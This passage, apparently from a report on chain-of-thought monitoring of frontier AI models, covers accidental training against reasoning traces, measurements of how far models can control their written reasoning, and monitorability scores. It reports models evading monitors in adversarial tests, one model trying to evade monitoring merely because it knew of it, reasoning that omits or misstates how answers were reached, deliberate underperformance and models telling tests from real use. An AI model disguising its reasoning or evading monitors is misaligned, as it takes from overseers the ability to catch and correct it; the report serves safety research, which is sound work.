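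OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately graded chains of thought. Nearly all of them used more samples than the accident affected, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but points out that training may change other properties faster, including whether a model mentions goals its developers would object to.

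Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Preventing accidental grading might not be enough. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on misleading habits. Rewarding good answers can also change how a model writes its chain of thought. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

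### How far models can control their written reasoning

A model needs some control over its chain of thought to tailor it to a reader. In early 2026, OpenAI and researchers at three universities measured this ability, which they call *controllability*. They paired more than 13,000 questions and tasks with instructions about the chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that followed the instruction.

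OpenAI reports that the lowest score was 0.1% and that no current frontier model exceeded 15.4%. The Decoder gives a maximum of 36.1%, but that score belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that OpenAI probably didn't count as current.

The models seemed to understand the instructions, since they followed similar ones in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. When GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR", it noted that it had already written the word, then wrote it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI called the low scores good news for monitoring, but said it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low.

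They later rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 15.4%, which wasn't limited to chains of that length.

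In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still answered correctly. That chain of thought contains no information about how the model reached its answer.

The cause of the increase is unclear. Astra's score rose during reinforcement learning, whereas in the earlier study reinforcement learning had cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI is fairly confident that directly grading the chain of thought wasn't a significant cause. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

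These tests measure how well a model follows an explicit request about the style or content of its reasoning. A model could score high and still write an ordinary chain of thought the rest of the time, so the scores don't show that a model disguises its reasoning when nobody has asked it to. But a high score removes one reason for confidence, because a developer can no longer argue that the model would be unable to disguise its reasoning.

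### Monitorability in 2026

*Monitorability* is how well someone can infer a property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes and does. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measure it by having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about the first. The monitor might have to detect whether a hint influenced an answer, which method the model used on a mathematics problem, or whether its code cheats. The score combines the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

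$$H(1-F)$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The checker from the start of this report, with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, would score 0.675.

OpenAI found that monitors reading only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitors needed, so the gap reflects missing information more than false accounts.

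On two of the tests, however, the gap remained even between longer chains of thought of equal length. The testers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. Hint tests look for this kind of distortion. On one of the two tests, which involved a patient's opinion about a health question, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. So the final answer may sometimes be more faithful than the chain of thought, the opposite of what Young found in open models.

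OpenAI also ran adversarial tests in which it instructed models to avoid detection. Astra sometimes succeeded and was better at avoiding detection than GPT-5.6 Sol. In some cases, Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor, which OpenAI had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol do. This is the most direct evidence here of distortion that responds to being checked, although it comes from artificial tests and OpenAI doesn't give a rate for ordinary use.

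OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. If a task requires written reasoning, evidence should therefore remain for a monitor to find, as METR had argued. But Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, so that argument now covers fewer tasks. Monitors that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better in a sabotage test, though the British result of 19% and 51% shows that combining the two can also make monitoring worse.

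OpenAI released Astra partly because its tests suggested the model broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags could mean better behaviour or behaviour that is harder to spot. The second explanation is more likely for deliberate underperformance, which can look like an honest mistake, than for destructive actions, which the record of a model's actions usually shows. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, praises OpenAI's openness but argues that the company seems to play down how much monitorability it has lost.

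In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how training had changed its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the study found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out detailed steps. It linked this decline in transparency to greater capability, design decisions, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company serving millions of requests has a reason to choose the larger one.

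The study treats its measurements as indirect indicators of risk. In some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI also stresses that the ability to alter reasoning doesn't prove that a model intends to deceive.

Exame reports another finding from November, in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding tool. A model that can tell tests from real use could explain itself differently in each, but a written suspicion doesn't show that it does. Researchers could check by running the same hint test with and without signs of an evaluation and comparing how often models disclose the hint in their explanations.
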